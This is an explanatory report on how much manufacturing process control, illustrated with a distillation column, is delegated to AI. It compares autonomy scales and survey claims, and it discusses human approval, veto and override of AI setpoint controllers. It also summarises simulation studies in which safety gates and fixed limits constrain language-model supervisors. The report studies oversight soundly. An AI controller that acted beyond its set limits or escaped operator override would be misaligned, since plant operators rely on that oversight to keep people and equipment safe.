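# How much manufacturing process control is delegated to AI, and what human oversight remains

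## What is process control, and what does it mean to delegate it?

Process control is the work of keeping the temperatures, pressures, flows and speeds of a production process where they should be. Refineries, breweries, cement kilns and drug factories all depend on it. People once did most of it by hand, reading gauges and turning valves. Engineers then moved the routine part into controllers that follow fixed formulas, and later into software that coordinates many controllers. More recently, some firms have begun to let systems trained on data choose the settings. A plant can use all of these together, while operators in a control room watch the process and step in when something goes wrong.

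That mixture makes it hard to say how much control manufacturers have handed to AI, since machines have adjusted steam valves for decades without it. The conventional equipment on a distillation column is a useful starting point.

### One control loop

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The mixture enters partway up. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, boils the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays, where it becomes richer in the components that boil most easily. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down and washes heavier material out of the rising vapour. The heavier product leaves at the bottom. More heat and more reflux give purer products but use more energy. White writes in *Distillation Improvement Opportunities Part 5*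 that distillation accounts for at least 40% of the energy used in refining and continuous chemical processing, and that, in White's experience, many columns, perhaps most, use more energy than they need.

Suppose the bottom product is pure enough when one tray is at 92 °C. That temperature is the setpoint. A sensor measures the tray temperature, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, and an actuator (here the steam valve on the reboiler) adjusts the heat. The cycle then repeats, usually every one to five seconds for a tray temperature controller, according to White.

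The standard conventional controller is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It computes the signal to the valve, *u*, from the gap between setpoint and measurement, *e*:

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int e(t)\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that has persisted, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. If cold feed cools the tray to 91.4 °C, the formula opens the steam valve further. It has no information about why the tray cooled, and it does not learn from what happened.

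Temperature is only a stand-in for purity, which is the real target. Analysers measure purity directly, but they are slow. White puts the typical delay at around ten minutes, sometimes much more, and says an analyser is commonly available less than 90% of the time. Plants therefore often calculate a running estimate of purity from temperature and pressure, and correct it whenever an analyser result comes in. Engineers fit this calculation to plant data, which makes it loosely related to machine learning, but it only estimates purity, and something else chooses what to do.

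### The layers above the loop

A person or another system still has to choose the setpoint of 92 °C. In the simplest arrangement, an operator types it in. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that one loop can also take its setpoint from another. Most of a modern plant's control structure consists of loops stacked in this way.

Advanced process control sits directly above the PID controllers and adjusts many setpoints together. A column needs it because its two ends interact. Extra reflux, for example, purifies the top product but disturbs the bottom one. White warns that separate temperature controllers at opposite ends may work in a simulation but seldom, if ever, do in practice. The usual remedy is model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of how the column responds to heat and reflux to predict the effects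 of possible moves. The software picks the moves that best keep every variable within its limits and recalculates when new measurements arrive. Its outputs are typically setpoints for the PID controllers (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2016).

Further up, the decisions become commercial and the pace slows.

| Layer | What it settles for the column | Who or what decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
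| Planning and scheduling | What feed to buy, how much product to ship and when | Managers and planners | Days to months |
| Optimization | The most profitable production level and purities | Process engineers, operators or optimization software | Hours to a few days |
| Advanced process control | Setpoints for reflux and tray temperature | Operators or control software | Seconds to minutes |
| Conventional controllers | Valve positions | PID controllers | Every few seconds or faster |
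| Safety shutdown system | Whether to stop the column | Separate equipment with preset limits | Watches continuously, acts rarely |

The timings are typical values, and the layer names are not standard. For instance, *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) puts economic optimization on a cycle of hours or days, while White groups "online optimisation" with control, at seconds to minutes.

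The third column of the table matters most for delegation. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, list the operator and the software as alternatives on both middle layers. Which one decides varies by plant and often by day. A plant can also have advanced control without using it. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* that in routine operation purity analysers are frequently out of service and operators leave advanced loops in manual.

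The safety shutdown system is separate from these controls. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit, whatever the controllers are doing. NIST describes such systems as often fully independent, so that a failure in ordinary control cannot disable them, although some newer designs exchange data with the control system. On a column, pressure relief valves back up the shutdown system. Alhazmi notes that an emergency shutdown halts production and exposes equipment to risks of its own, which is one reason plants want a control-room operator to step in earlier when a disturbance is too much for the automatic layers.

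In factories that make separate items, such as car parts, much of the control is on/off logic. For example, a drill starts only after the part is clamped and the guard has closed. A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, runs the sequence. NIST observes that these setups generally lack a central control server or operator screen and run with minimal human involvement. A stamping line can therefore look highly autonomous while containing no AI. Unlike a column full of boiling liquid, it can also stop between parts.

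### What changes when an AI controller chooses the setpoints

In this report, an AI controller is one that has learned from data or simulation how to choose setpoints or control actions. It can replace the optimization software or the predictive controller, or operate above both in the control hierarchy. The PID loops usually remain in place.

In advisory mode, the AI controller might recommend raising the tray from 92 °C to 92.6 °C, and an operator decides whether to do it. In closed-loop mode, the AI controller sends the new setpoint straight to the PID controller. Microsoft's sales leaflet *How manufacturers put autonomous systems to work* gives a similar example from plastics, in which the AI system either recommends a higher extruder pressure because of the air humidity or applies it directly. The leaflet also describes a mixed arrangement in which the system handles decisions that must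 be made within five seconds and leaves slower ones to people.

"Closed loop" and "closed-loop mode" mean different things. To a control engineer, a closed loop is any loop with feedback, including the one run by the PID controller on the tray. In closed-loop mode, the system carries out its own decisions without prior approval. An AI controller in advisory mode sits above dozens of closed loops, but its own decisions need approval before they are carried out.

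*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested closed-loop mode on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model received the purities, flows and feed conditions and set new purity targets for the top and bottom products. A conventional predictive controller then pursued those targets, so the language model did not control the valves directly. The study compared this setup's accumulated error over time with that of the same predictive controller working alone. When the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, the error with the language model was at most about 36% of the error without it. When the column had to hold steady against disturbances in the feed, the error with the language model was roughly ten times as large.

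These results come from one simulated column, and the headline figures come from one language model. A second model also handled disturbances badly, so that part of the finding looks more reliable than the rest. The split still makes sense given the layers of control, because conventional control is built for fast correction, and choosing the next operating point is a different job. A plant might reasonably delegate that choice to a language model while leaving fast correction to conventional control.

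Advisory mode would have looked odd in this setup. A recommendation every five minutes comes to 288 a day, from a single column.

### Automation and autonomy

Engineers usually distinguish automation, which means carrying out a fixed rule, from autonomy, which means choosing an action in circumstances not specified in advance. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) gave the US military a strict version of this distinction. It says autonomy results from delegating a decision to an entity that may act within specific boundaries, while a system governed by "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations" is automated. An autonomous system must put together and select its own courses of action. The board's 2012 report, as described in FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, used the word to mean almost the opposite, the automation of a particular function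 within programmed limits.

A PID controller is automation in the strict sense, while a system that diagnosed an unfamiliar fault and devised a remedy would be autonomous. Advanced process control falls between the two, and experts disagree about how to classify it.

The argument for calling the software autonomous is that nobody specified its moves in advance. Engineers supplied a model, a set of limits and an objective, and the software calculates a new combination of moves every cycle, including combinations no operator has tried. Pier Vittorio Rebba, who heads the autonomous operations business at the equipment maker ABB, says in Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch* that advanced process control and real-time optimization already make autonomous decisions within tight boundaries. He argues for them on economic grounds, because a cautious operator leaves a safety margin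 that costs money over thousands of hours. White's columns with too much reflux are an example.

In ordinary predictive control, however, the model, limits and objective stay fixed until an engineer changes them. Given the same state and measurements, the software makes the same moves. If the feed contains something the model does not cover, the software cannot reformulate the problem. Tom Fiske, in Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* (2020), reserves the term "autonomy" for systems that anticipate and adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Ordinary predictive control does this only to the extent that feedback corrects for errors in its model.

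Both sides describe the machinery correctly, but their definitions of autonomous control produce very different counts. By Rebba's definition, plants have had it for decades, while by Fiske's, very few have much of it. An ABB executive also has an obvious interest in a definition under which ABB's customers are already well along. "Advanced" is a relative term too, and NTNU teaching slides apply it to almost anything added to basic PID loops.

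Replacing "autonomy" with "AI" doesn't help, because "AI" is also used loosely. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies. Most of it concerns machine learning and language models, but its definitions also include "non-machine-learning-based AI", with ladder logic, a decades-old way of programming on/off sequences, as an example. By that definition, the stamping line runs on AI. A more useful test here is whether engineers wrote the rule for choosing an action or the system learned it.

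### Who chooses, within what limits, and who can step in

Delegating control means giving a system the authority to make a class of decisions within stated limits. Three aspects of this delegation can vary independently, but a single autonomy level for a whole plant combines them into one rating.

One part of delegation is who chooses the action, which is the difference between advisory and closed-loop mode. People usually mean this part when they talk about delegating control.

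AI controllers in closed-loop mode can also differ in how wide their operating limits are. One may be allowed to move the tray setpoint only between 91.5 and 92.5 °C, while another may move it between 80 and 110 °C, change the feed rate and shut the column down. Alhazmi's experiment shows how precisely engineers can set such limits. A language model supervised a simulated chemical plant with no person approving its decisions. It could move nine setpoints within fixed bounds, switch on two groups of ready-made control loops, run four pre-audited procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown, but it could not move a valve. Software checked every proposal against fixed rules and tested changes to setpoints and loops in a six-hour simulation before they took effect.

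Under those limits, the models Alhazmi tested stabilized almost every disturbance that shut the plant down when only its basic controllers were running. But Alhazmi had chosen the five core safety scenarios so that the full set of conventional controls could handle them, and the models were allowed to switch those controls on. Some of the models' skill was therefore in knowing when to turn on the existing automation. They also sometimes intervened in upsets that would have corrected themselves.

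Limits can be badly placed as well as too wide. Rosenthal also tested the column with a software gate that simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and blocked any that broke one of nine constraints. In one large batch of runs, the gate intervened 590 times, but 534 of those interventions happened because the column's target purity lay exactly on a safety limit. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many proposals were reckless.

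Oversight also depends on who can intervene and whether they can do so in time. An operator may be able to override a setpoint, put a loop in manual or switch the AI controller off. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise limiting active AI control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For example, if the column's purity analyser lags by ten minutes and the AI controller picks new targets every five, a second set of targets is already in force and a third is due by the time the operator sees the first effect of the original set on the product.

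## What do the steps from fully human to fully autonomous mean?

An autonomy scale expresses the division of work between people and machines as a number. Most industrial scales run from 0 to 5, like the scale for self-driving cars that inspired some of them, but the same number can stand for quite different arrangements. The distillation column is a convenient test case. Suppose its owner can control the tray temperature in any of four ways:

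- Manual operation: the operator reads the temperature and adjusts the steam valve.
- Conventional control: the operator types in a setpoint of 92 °C and the PID controller adjusts the valve.
- AI advice with approval: an AI controller proposes 92.6 °C and passes it to the PID controller once the operator approves.
- AI in closed loop: the AI controller sends the new setpoint without asking, while an operator watches and can override it.

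### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled vehicles that searched the seabed and recovered objects. It lists ten levels, each a different way of dividing a decision between the operator and a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the levels in the form that later writers usually cite. The table applies them to the choice of tray setpoint.

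| Level | What the computer does | On the column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator chooses the setpoint unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists possible setpoints and their expected effects |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends 92.6 °C |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The setpoint changes when the operator accepts |
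| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The setpoint changes after two minutes unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The setpoint changes and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator has to open a log to find the change |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A message appears only for changes the software rates as important |
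| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The setpoint changes with no message and no override |

The 1978 wording differs from the 2000 version in two ways that matter for a plant. At level 1, a person makes the decision but may leave a computer to carry it out, as when an operator types in 92 °C and a PID controller holds that temperature. At level 6, the person has plenty of time to stop the action, whereas the 2000 version allows only a restricted time.

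For the choice of setpoint, manual operation and conventional control are both level 1. AI advice that a human must approve is level 5. AI in closed loop is level 6 if the software allows time for a veto before acting and level 7 if it acts at once.

The steam valve's position rates higher, at level 7 or 8. Under conventional control, the PID controller adjusts the valve every few seconds without operator approval, and the operator learns of the change from a display. An ordinary control loop can therefore score as low as 1 or as high as 8, depending on whether the decision being rated is the setpoint or the valve position. This variation becomes a problem only when someone applies the scale to a whole plant, because Sheridan and Verplank wrote it for one decision at a time.

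Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. They reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers need a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far.

In all four arrangements, a sensor measures the column's temperature. In manual operation, the operator does the rest. Conventional control carries out the action, but the operator still works out the setpoint. An AI controller also does the analysis, whether it advises or runs in closed loop. These two AI arrangements differ only in who decides, so three of their four ratings are the same. Averaging the four ratings would make it harder to see whether a person still approves each change.

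### The industrial ladders

Industrial scales usually describe a plant or a unit rather than a decision. ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, calls its scale a five-level model, although it also has a level 0.

At ARC's level 0, nothing happens automatically. At level 1, the equipment mainly supplies data to help people decide. Level 2 is regulatory automation, and ARC gives the PID loop as its example. Level 3, advanced regulatory automation, adds conditions. A level 2 labelling machine labels every bottle, while a level 3 machine recognises underfilled bottles and pushes them off the line. People still have to be available for abnormalities that the programmers did not foresee.

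In ARC's scale, true autonomy begins at level 4, "select autonomy". In its example, a system detects that a pump is about to fail, switches to a standby pump and notifies people of both. People then repair the pump and return the system to its autonomous state. At level 5, people may not need to intervene at all, as with driverless haul trucks in a mine. Chemical Processing's *What Level Of Autonomous Operations Is Your Facility?* (2020) gives the same definitions, with early results from a survey that used them.

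No level on this scale requires machine learning. Plants have long had standby pumps that start automatically when the pressure falls, and only the prediction of the failure in ARC's example is newer. The scale also has no separate level for AI advice that a person must approve. Adding an AI adviser to the column automates nothing more, so the column stays at level 2. If the AI changed the setpoints itself, in closed loop, the column would reach level 3 or 4, depending on whether routine setpoint changes count as true autonomy or as better regulation.

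The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa also uses levels 0 to 5. The fullest definitions are in Yokogawa's *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry*:

- Levels 0 and 1 are manual or semi-automatic. The plant has few instruments, and people do many operations by hand from paper instructions.
- At level 2, automated, the control system performs most of the production process. People are responsible for safety and handle anything abnormal.
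- Level 3, semi-autonomous, mixes automated equipment with autonomous components, and people coordinate the whole. An autonomous component has to learn, adapt and optimize itself in situations that nobody programmed in advance.
- At level 4, autonomous orchestration, most subsystems run autonomously and in step with one another, but only under specific conditions. Outside those conditions, operators take over.
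- Level 5 needs no human interaction. Yokogawa calls it highly idealised, and then describes a further stage above it, in which several autonomous plants cooperate.

Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy*, which reports on a 2020 survey of over 500 decision-makers, gives a much shorter version of the definitions. It appears to list "semi-automated" as level 2 and "automated" as level 1, the reverse of what the longer definitions imply. This could be a layout error, but following it would move conventional control from level 2 to level 1 in the column.

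Yokogawa's level 3 requires learning, so it is the only step on these scales that comes close to marking the introduction of an AI controller. The column reaches level 3 when the AI controls it in closed loop. When the AI only advises, either level 2 or level 3 is defensible, because the AI component learns but an operator makes every decision.

ABB has published more than one version of its autonomy levels. In *Autonomous systems*, Gamer and Isaksson propose six levels as a work in progress, based mainly on the scope of the automated task and the role of the human. Gamer, Isaksson and three colleagues then developed the scheme for process plants in *The autonomous industrial plant* (*Journal of Process Control*, 2020).

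Level 0 in the ABB scheme means no autonomy, but Gamer and Isaksson say that extensive low-level automation may still be in place, so a column with many PID loops can be at level 0. Level 1 is assistance, such as decision support. At level 2 the system takes control for limited periods when an operator asks it to, and the operator sets its targets. At level 3 the system takes control in certain situations while people confirm its proposed solutions or act as a fallback. At level 4 it has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions. At level 5 it is in control in all situations, and people may be absent.

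Gamer and Isaksson see an important change between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 the human remains in active control, and from level 3 the human is "in a passive role at most". Control Global also puts the change there, with operators leading at levels 0 to 2, the system leading at 3 and 4, and no human intervention at 5.

The line between active and passive operators is unclear when AI gives advice. An operator who approves each new setpoint is using decision support (level 1) but also confirming proposed solutions (level 3), so the same person doing the same job could be classed as either.

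A second ABB article, Wiese's *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, translates the car levels more directly. Wiese compares manual operation during start-up to level 0 and a control loop to level 1, because a level 1 driver-assistance system controls either steering or speed but not both. Wiese says most operators run their plants at level 2, watching from the control room and stepping in when an alarm sounds. Level 3 is roughly a continuously running plant with a few service staff on site. Wiese considers level 4 a long way off for most industries.

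### The same column, different numbers

Only some of the numbers below come directly from the published texts. For example, ARC and Wiese both mention control loops, but the AI controller's placements come from applying each definition to the column.

| Scale | Manual | Conventional control | AI advice with approval | AI in closed loop, operator watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for the setpoint (1–10) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
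| ARC Advisory Group (0–5) | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Yokogawa (0–5) | 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Gamer and Isaksson, ABB (0–5) | 0 | 0 | 1 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Wiese, ABB (0–5) | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

ARC rates manual operation as level 1 if the operator makes decisions using data on screens. Under Gamer and Isaksson's scheme, closed-loop operation would be level 2 if the operator switched the AI controller on only for short periods.

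The industrial scales disagree most about conventional control, the oldest technology they cover. It is rated level 0, 1 or 2, and ABB alone has used all three. A manager who reports "level 2" might mean a PID loop, an alert operator in a control room or an AI controller that takes charge on request. ABB's *Autonomous systems*, a separate article with the same title as Gamer and Isaksson's, acknowledges that industrial automation did not yet have definitions as clear as those for cars.

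Wiese's row is also odd because an AI can take over a decision from the operator without changing the level. With conventional control, an operator who watches the column and steps in on an alarm is at level 2. If an AI controller starts choosing the setpoint and the operator keeps watching, the level can still be 2.

If an ordinary predictive controller replaced the AI controller, it would still move the setpoint without approval, but it would have learned nothing. The level would stay the same on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which considers only the division of authority, and on ARC's, whose definitions do not depend on how the software works. It would fall from 3 to 2 on Yokogawa's scale because the component would no longer learn. Gamer and Isaksson warn against confusing AI with autonomy and treat AI as a means of achieving it, although their level 4 includes learning. A high level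 on most of these scales is therefore weak evidence that a plant uses AI.

### Approval, veto and notification

The levels are easier to compare when authority is considered separately from the breadth of the task and the resources a machine controls. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, written for the US Air Force, Miller (2005) distinguishes three ways a machine can be more automated. It can take on a broader task, do the task with less supervision, or control more resources. Miller compares this to a subordinate arranging a business trip. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" is a broader task than booking a particular flight. A subordinate who hands over finished tickets has more authority than one who checks every choice, and one who can spend $5,000 without asking has more resources than one limited to $100.

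On the distillation column, the task might be to hold a tray temperature, keep the product pure or make the most profitable product. The resources might be one steam valve, or the heat, reflux and feed together. Authority covers only what the system may do without a person. Miller divides it into seven categories, from least to most: no authority, monitoring and criticizing a person's work, recommending actions, acting with approval, acting subject to override, acting and informing a person, and full authority.

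Moving from recommendation to approval changes little. The operator makes the decision either way, but with approval the software enters it.

The major change is from approval to override, which is the boundary between advisory mode and closed-loop mode. It reverses the effect of doing nothing. Suppose the AI controller proposes a setpoint every five minutes and the operator spends an hour dealing with another column. Under approval, the column stays at its old setpoint for the hour, whereas under override the setpoint may change twelve times without anyone considering the changes. Keeping the old setpoint is not always safer, for example if the feed has changed, but the operator is responsible for each move under approval and for noticing the bad ones under override.

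At the next step, Miller's "inform" category, the system reports what it has done and the supervisor can no longer cancel it. Most plants could end up close to this without adopting it as policy. Miller acknowledges that under override there may be no guarantee that a person can intervene in time, or that intervening won't make the system unstable. With a purity analyser as slow as the column's, an operator with a working override button is in practice closer to being informed than to having a veto.

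A system with full authority no longer has to report what it does. This doesn't reduce the operator's control, because the operator already had no veto, but it leaves investigators without the system's account of what happened.

Few of the steps on the industrial ladders correspond to these changes. ARC's step from 1 to 2 does transfer authority, but over the valve and to a fixed formula. The step from 2 to 3 adds conditions that the program can handle. The step from 3 to 4 adds both new situations and a form of authority, since the system switches pumps and then notifies people. On Yokogawa's ladder, going from 3 to 4 means running more subsystems autonomously and coordinating them, and going from 4 to 5 means this is no longer limited to certain conditions. Neither Yokogawa step specifies when an operator stops approving changes or can no longer veto them.

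Gamer and Isaksson's levels come closer. From level 2 to level 3, people move from active control to confirming or standing by, and at level 4 they no longer confirm. From level 4 to level 5, though, the change is again mainly in scope, from certain situations to all of them. Wiese's level 3 depends partly on how many people are on site, but a small crew could still approve every important change.

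On almost all of the scales, an AI controller that an operator can override would get the same level whether its operating limits were narrow or wide.

### Is one number enough?

Even the scale for cars merges three separate things into a single ladder, according to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025): how restricted the driving environment is, who performs the driving tasks, and how far a human serves as the fallback. Combining them does limited harm for a car, which is one machine with one driver, but a process plant has many units and layers of control, and different people oversee them.

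In *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz describe an imaginary plant with three units. Using the levels from the 2020 ABB paper, they put two parts of its control hierarchy at level 0, two at level 3 and one at level 5. The average is 2.2, although no part operates at level 2. ARC likewise expects different units and production lines to be at different levels, so its scale works better for a unit than for a site.

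Borghesan and colleagues also show that a plant may need the opposite fallback from a self-driving car. When the car's system reaches its limits, the human is usually expected to take over. But if a plant's operators work from a distant control room and the connection fails, the automation has to take over from them, or separate safety equipment has to pause or shut down the process. A scale built around a human fallback does not easily capture this case. It could give the same number to a plant with excellent operators but no safe way of running without them as to one that can run safely unattended for an hour.

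Cihon and colleagues inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They rated each application separately on impact, meaning what an agent can do and where, and oversight, meaning how people direct and monitor it. GPT-Academic could take arbitrary actions in an unconstrained environment but always consulted its user. Dream Team ran in a more protected environment, but its agents could proceed without consulting anyone. Combining the ratings into a single score would mean giving one of these differences more weight or letting them cancel out.

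Raters can also disagree when they rate each aspect of autonomy separately. Cihon and colleagues had three raters, whose overall agreement was 0.64 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.30 for the range of actions an agent could take. They rated just ten systems, all software agents rather than process controllers, but process controllers are probably also hard to rate consistently. If three researchers with access to the code disagree about what a system can do, a plant manager may do no better on a form with five ratings than on a form with one.

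Both approaches are open to a more basic doubt, which is that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with this point in their reply to a critique by the human factors researcher Kaber. The models' predictions have not matched observations in real settings. Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions are a model of this type, so rating them separately describes the design more clearly but may not predict how well an operator will perform.

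Ladders have practical uses. Gamer and Isaksson want customers and suppliers to be able to say where they are, where they want to be and what stands in the way. ARC offers to tell firms how they compare with their peers. These uses are commercial, but a manager planning investment across twenty sites needs some way to compare them. The car scale has also been useful well beyond marketing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a different ARC that concerns AI agents, cites it as a scale that can anchor both regulation and industry practice.

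The TrustX framework itself uses a single scale, which covers only the user's role. Its five levels run from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues for replacing several overlapping autonomy frameworks for AI in research with one, whose six levels measure only human intervention. Capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk are each reported separately.

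That seems the best answer to the objection. A single ladder can work if it measures one thing, which for oversight is authority over a particular decision. A plant-wide level can roughly describe how modern a site is, but a manager, insurer or regulator can't use it to find out whether anyone approves the tray setpoint. The comparison table shows that the level may stay the same when that approval is added or removed.

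A ladder of autonomy levels may also encourage the wrong goal, since it suggests that higher is better. A 2026 trend report from ACHEMA, the process industry's trade fair, warns that the highest level of autonomy is not necessarily the most economical. It advises firms to start by choosing which functions to make autonomous, and notes that the choice will differ between a batch plant with changing products and a continuously running refinery.

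A more useful one-line record for the column would state that the AI controller sets the tray temperature between 91.5 and 92.5 °C, the operator can override it, and the PID controller holds the last accepted setpoint if the AI controller fails. A plant would need such a line for every decision it delegates, which is more work than picking a number from 0 to 5. Someone would also have to keep the list current, because an operator can switch a loop to manual mid-shift.

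## How autonomous do managers say their plants are?

In most surveys, managers give a single autonomy level for a whole plant or company, or report only whether the firm uses a given technology, so the results don't show which decisions are delegated. The ratings are high. In the newest large survey, published in 2026, energy and chemicals executives rated their operations 3.52 out of 5 on average, and about 31% chose full autonomy. But most of the surveys' sponsors sell automation or industrial software, and many of the questions cover automation in general, not just AI.

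### The newest ratings

Schneider Electric, a French company that makes power and industrial control equipment, including process control systems, released its Global Autonomous Maturity Report in March 2026. It worked on the research with the polling firm Censuswide and the consultancy Development Economics. According to Schneider Electric's *Global Study Shows Energy Industry Ramping Up Investment in Autonomous Operations* (2026), the respondents were 400 senior energy and chemicals executives from 12 countries in North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf. Soyka (2026), in *Global Autonomous Adoption*, counts plant managers among them. Schneider also owns the industrial software company AVEVA, and the announcement of the results promotes the two companies' work for Shell, ADNOC and Baosteel.

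The survey used ARC Advisory Group's scale, on which an ordinary PID loop is level 2 and "true" autonomy begins at level 4. Schneider's announcements describe the scale but do not give the wording of the question. The average answer was 3.52, and the average ambition for 2030 was 4.02. Gwenaelle Avice Huet, an executive vice president at Schneider, presented the first figure as "70% autonomy". That percentage is the level divided by five, not the share of decisions made by machines. By the same arithmetic, a plant with nothing more advanced than PID loops would be 40% autonomous.

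The share of managers who say their plants are fully autonomous varies widely by country. Schneider Electric's *Europa riskerar att halka efter i klimatomställningen*, a Swedish announcement of the European results, gives 31% worldwide, 25% in Europe and 8% in the UK, the lowest of the 12 countries. Energetica India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in Autonomous Energy Operations* (2026) reports 48% for India, with another 30% at level 4. Among all respondents, 47% aim to be fully autonomous within five years, compared with 73% in India.

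If the 31% and the average come from the same question, the other 69% of respondents average about 2.9, just under level 3 (advanced regulatory automation). The overall average of 3.52 therefore describes few plants, because it combines this majority with a large group claiming the top level. LNS Research, which surveyed 300 people about autonomous plants, warned that aggregate scores are a poor guide to any one branch of the chemical industry. In its results, petrochemical plants resembled refineries, but branches less like petrochemicals varied more.

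The national samples were probably small. Every UK percentage that Automation Magazine reports from the survey is a multiple of four, which fits a sample of 25, and the Indian percentages fit a sample of 33. If those numbers are right, the 8% represents two British executives and the 48% represents 16 Indian ones. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but one more British executive at level 5 would have raised the UK figure to 12%. All of these percentages are shares of respondents, so they do not show how much of the countries' plants or production runs autonomously.

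Regional averages differ less. Jenkins's *From 'automated' to 'autonomous'* reports averages of 3.78 for Asia and the Gulf states and 3.31 for North America, where the target for 2030 is 4.16.

Four months earlier, Schneider Electric's *Middle East Sets the Pace for Autonomous Operations in Energy Sector* (2025) announced the survey's Middle Eastern results and contrasted them with a global energy sector that "typically operates at Levels 1 or 2" of the same scale. The company gave no source for that statement, which is hard to reconcile with a global average of 3.52. The timing makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because Energetica India reports that the fieldwork took place in September and October 2025, before either announcement.

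Schneider's description of level 3 also leaves people less to do than ARC's. ARC expects people to be available for unforeseen abnormalities, while in Schneider Electric's method notes the technology only informs them when something unexpected happens.

### Ratings and forecasts from 2020

Yokogawa, which sells control systems to the same industries, commissioned an earlier survey from the research company Omdia. In June and July 2020, Omdia surveyed 504 decision-makers at companies in seven process industries, including refining, chemicals, drugs and power generation (Yokogawa 2020). It used Yokogawa's own levels of autonomy to ask about the present and about expectations for 2023 and 2030. The results appear in Yokogawa's *A Digital Transformation Leaders' Guide to Industrial Autonomy*.

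| Level | 2020 | Expected for 2023 | Expected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous operations | 1% | 19% | 64% |
| 4, autonomous orchestration | 9% | 36% | 22% |
| 3, semi-autonomous | 30% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, automated | 33% | 13% | 3% |
| 1, semi-automated | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| 0, manual | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The managers' answers average level 2.2 for 2020, 3.6 for 2023 and 4.5 for 2030. Levels 1 and 2 together account for 57% of the 2020 answers. Yokogawa's publications differ on the order of these two levels.

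Almost two-thirds of respondents expected their primary operations to reach level 5 within ten years, which means running without human interaction. The share was highest in Asia-Pacific, at 71%, compared with 58% in North America and 56% in Western Europe.

The 2020 ratings look somewhat generous compared with other answers in the same survey. Although 40% of respondents chose level 3 or above, only 30% said their companies had implemented semi-autonomous or autonomous operations in projects. Another 34% were running pilots. At least 10% of respondents therefore claimed level 3 or higher without reporting an implemented project, perhaps because their companies were running pilots.

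Omdia also asked which activities ran unattended. Yokogawa reports that in 2020, between 9% and 14% of respondents said this of each of four activities: process monitoring, asset monitoring, quality control and process operations. Between 19% and 26% expected each to run unattended by 2023. The 2020 figures are close to the 10% of respondents at levels 4 and 5, which suggests that most respondents at level 3 still had staff watching the process.

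In answer to a separate question about decisions, 67% of respondents expected significant automation of most decision-making processes in 2023, 31% expected automation of basic decisions and 2% expected little or none. The shares for 2020 were 55%, 28% and 17%. The 55% most likely refers to basic decisions, because Yokogawa describes companies as moving from basic to significant automation. If so, no more than 28% of respondents thought most of their decision-making was already automated.

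This comes closer to measuring delegation than a plant-wide autonomy level does. But "decision-making processes in plant operations" could include anything from setting a valve to scheduling production, and the decisions don't have to involve AI.

ARC Advisory Group and *Control*, a trade magazine, ran another survey at about the same time, using the scale that Schneider later adopted. In the questionnaire, which is public, ARC asked people to "assess the level of Maturity in your organization segments" for autonomous operations, from level 0 to level 5. The five segments were raw materials handling, the best production plant, finished goods, field operations and maintenance, and planning and scheduling. ARC also asked what levels people expected in two years.

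Control openly invited process industry users to compare their companies with others, so the respondents were self-selected. Chemical Processing published interim results in October 2020, giving no sample size but reporting that half the responses came from North America. Over 45% of respondents placed their best plant at level 3. Just over 35% expected that plant to be at level 3 in two years, and a similar share expected level 4. Most thought level 5 would take longer. Respondents rated maintenance, planning and raw materials handling lower than production.

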